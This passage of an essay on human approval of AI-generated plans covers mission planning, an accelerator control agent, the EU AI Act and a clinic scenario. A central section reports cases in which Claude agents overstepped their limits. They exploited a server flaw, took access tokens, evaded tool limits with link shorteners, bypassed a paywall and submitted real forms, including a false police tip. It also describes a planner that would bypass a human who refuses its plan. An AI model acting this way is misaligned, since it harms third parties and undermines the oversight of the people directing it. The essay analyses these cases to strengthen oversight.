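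Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, give such rules a formal structure. They separate proposing an action, evaluating it and executing the result. A function takes what the program does (such as requesting authorization), what the human does (such as engaging with the request) and the context, and returns the kind of interaction that follows. The context consists of the division of authority and the human's level of attention. They describe five kinds:

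| Interaction | Who chooses the action | Who executes it |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The program | The program |
| Advice | The human, after hearing a proposal | The human |
| Authorization | The program proposes and the human accepts or refuses | The program, or the human after a refusal |
| Teleoperation | The human | The human, by remote control |
| Recovery, for example when attention is too low | A fallback procedure | Depends on the procedure |

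A machine can propose "take the bridge" as advice, in which case the human drives, or for authorization, in which case the machine drives if the human approves. In this version of authorization, the human takes control after refusing a proposal, whereas most coding agents respond to a refusal by writing another plan. The clinic's plan should specify what happens after a refusal, because a manager who refuses a route at 17:34 may not have time to choose one herself.

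Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary decision models can represent all of this. But separating the stages lets someone change the approval rule without rewriting the model of roads and vehicles.

One of their examples also shows how a planner could come to treat approval as a cost. A robot and a human have to choose a bridge. Left to herself, the human takes a safe one, which is worth 16.6 to her. The robot proposes another, worth 132 if she accepts. If ρ is the probability that she accepts, the expected value of giving the advice is:

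```
ρ × 132 + (1 − ρ) × 16.6
```

Acting alone, the robot would choose a third bridge, worth 120. Advising her is therefore better only if she accepts at least 90 percent of the time.

However, the three numbers aren't based on the same values. The human counts a reward that comes one step later at 20 percent of its size, while the robot counts it at 99 percent. The 132 depends on her adopting the robot's patience when she accepts. By her own standard, the proposed bridge is worth only 14.7, so she would be right to refuse it. A planner that relied on this comparison could bypass her because she disagrees with the planner, which is when she most needs the power to refuse. Human authority should therefore be a fixed limit that the planner can't trade against expected reward.

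### Rovers and a particle accelerator

The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, are the best-known example of people working with machine-made plans in a serious operation. *MAPGEN* (Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, 2004) describes the system that ground staff used to build each rover's activity plan every Martian day. The system was mixed-initiative, meaning that people and a program both worked on one plan. Staff could edit activities in an existing tool that also modelled the rover's resources, and a constraint-based planner helped with scheduling and reasoning about time.

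The aim was to do as much science as possible while keeping the rovers safe and within their resource limits. According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, MAPGEN was critical to the mission and still in daily use after more than two years. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and other developers of the system, identifies shortcomings in the deployed version and describes work to fix some of them.

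Two years of daily use is good evidence that trained staff could work with such a planner on a deadline. But we can't infer from it how many faulty plans they caught, or whether a different display would have helped them catch more. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since the staff were specialists whose job was planning, whereas the clinic's manager has 90 minutes and a building full of patients.

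*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a framework that applies plan approval to language-model agents in scientific facilities and other places where mistakes have serious consequences. The framework writes a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of each step, before using any tool. If plan review is on, operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. They can also inspect code before it runs. Analyses that only read data may run without approval, but every step that controls a machine requires it.

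The team installed Osprey in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. In the published example, a user asked it to measure how the beam's size changed as certain magnets moved together and apart. The system had to find the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, look up the smallest and largest gaps between the magnets over three days, write a script and run it. The script tested 30 positions in both directions, taking five readings at each, and the beam stayed stable, as it should have.

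Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need hours to prepare this by hand, but they didn't time it. The demonstration shows that the system can carry out a complicated request on a real machine. Nobody tested whether operators notice a bad step, so the demonstration provides no evidence about how well they oversee the system.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. High-risk uses include prioritizing the dispatch of emergency services and triaging emergency patients, so a program that decides which patients on stretchers have to wait might qualify.

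The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The article doesn't mention plans, but a readable plan would help with several of its demands:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a readable plan contributes |
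|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Expected steps and times that make a delay stand out, but little about what the system is bad at |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Almost nothing, and an orderly plan may encourage that tendency |
| Interpret its output correctly | Purposes and reasons, provided that the terms have a fixed meaning |
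| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Separate steps to refuse or change, with effects that show which ones nobody can undo |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Safe stopping points, though the provider still has to build a control that stops the system |

The second demand is the hardest to meet with a better display. Even if a provider shows the manager a perfectly clear plan, she may still be inclined to approve whatever the program proposes.

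### Would a plan have caught Claude's unintended actions?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides real cases for testing the argument. The company reported that its Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link shorteners to avoid a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

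Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* give details of each case. The answers in the table are a judgement based on those details, not Anthropic's assessment. They assume someone had agreed a plan with the agent beforehand and that a program compared each action with the plan before the agent took it.

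| What Claude did | Could the check have flagged it? |
|---|---|
| Submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or closed | Yes. The plan would name the practice copy, and the real form has a different address. |
| Ran commands on a university's server after its public analysis tool returned an error | Yes, if the plan limited Claude to the tool's normal use. A step like "get the results from the university's server" would also fit the break-in. |
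| Took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's map and queried the server directly | Only if the plan specified how to use the map. |
| Submitted a form several times, despite an instruction to stop before the final submission | Only if the checker knew which click was final. Claude expected another confirmation page, and the checker might have too. |
| Sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police | Probably not. Claude was working on example tasks on random webpages, and its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. |
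| Used link shorteners to get around a length limit on its fetch tool | Probably not. A plan would list the pages to fetch, and few users would think to include a limit on the tool. |

A check would have helped most where something blocked a planned step. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. An agent that has only a goal can treat a failed page as a reason to find another way. In Miller's scheme, a subordinate with a plan has to report when it can't carry out the plan. Claude had an occasion to do that with the practice form, the university's tool and the map.

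In other cases, whether the plan permits an action would depend on its wording. Later in October, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorisation to reach aggregate voter counts for the state of Georgia (The Straits Times, *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall*). A plan to "get the voter counts" would permit this, but a plan to "find out what the counts cost and ask before buying them" wouldn't.

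A rule about authority would have worked better for the police tip than a list of steps. If Claude had needed approval before sending anything to an outside organization, the rule would have covered the tip and both of the other cases involving forms. Someone would also have known about the tip on 18 July, when Claude sent it, instead of 28 September, when Anthropic discovered it.

The July incidents show a different limit. According to Mint, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected. Attacking what everyone took for a test system would have matched the plan, because the mistake was in the plan's description of the world. One model stopped when it realized that its target was real. A checker that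 flagged only departures from the plan would not have prompted it to stop.

In response to the October findings, Anthropic extended its suspension of live internet access to all internal evaluations. This is cruder than checking a plan, but it also prevents harmful actions on live sites that no plan anticipated. It is suitable for tests, but an agent that has to book a real ambulance needs access to the real booking site.

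### When the plan looks fine

A hospital with 300 patients might need a plan with 1,000 steps. At five seconds per step, reading it would take 83 minutes, nearly all the time before the flood. A hierarchy helps, because the manager can read the main tasks and open only the ones that worry her, while a program checks every step against her limits. But she hasn't really approved the steps she didn't open, so the record should separate what she read from what the program checked.

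Harm can also come from details too small to appear in the steps on the screen. In a demonstration of Osprey, a user asks which turbines in a wind farm are performing below industry standards and need maintenance. One of the plan's six steps retrieves the standards. The rule that puts every turbine below 75 percent efficiency into the maintenance group appears only in that step's output, so somebody could approve all six steps without seeing it. Bansal and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent fixes a programming bug but removes an unrelated feature as a side effect.

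The program should choose which steps to show by their consequences, so that even a small step appears at the top level if nobody can undo it. Showing more detail everywhere would make the plan too long again. The program can do this only for effects in its domain model, so any effect missing from the model will also be missing from the screen.

Some goals, rules and priorities never appear in any plan. Miller calls this background a "backplane". For example, a football captain doesn't tell his players not to shoot their opponents, and the rule book doesn't mention guns. Some machines already have a little of this background built in, such as uncrewed aircraft that return to a set point when they lose their control signal. Miller also wanted a planner to warn the supervisor before starting a plan that would reduce an aircraft's fuel to the level at which it has to turn back. Language models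 have learned far more of these unwritten rules than anyone could program in 2014, but the false police tip shows that they don't always act on them. The most important rules therefore still need to be explicit limits.

Approval can also become a habit. A manager who has approved 40 good plans will probably skim the next one. The experiments by Shekhar and colleagues don't address this problem, because their simulated human became more likely to accept good advice as attention increased. At one point on the map, acceptance rose from 56 percent at very low attention to 92 percent at high attention. When approval is routine, people accept proposals because they aren't paying attention. The framework could include such a person if its designers replaced the acceptance rule.

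One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Osprey has a selective approval setting, and a clinic could require approval only for steps that would be hard to reverse. This lets people focus on the decisions that matter, as long as someone has sorted the steps correctly.

Another is to test the overseer. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screening to keep staff alert and measure how many they find. During flood drills, the clinic's program could include a few plans with a known fault, such as no return trip, and show the manager afterwards which ones she missed.
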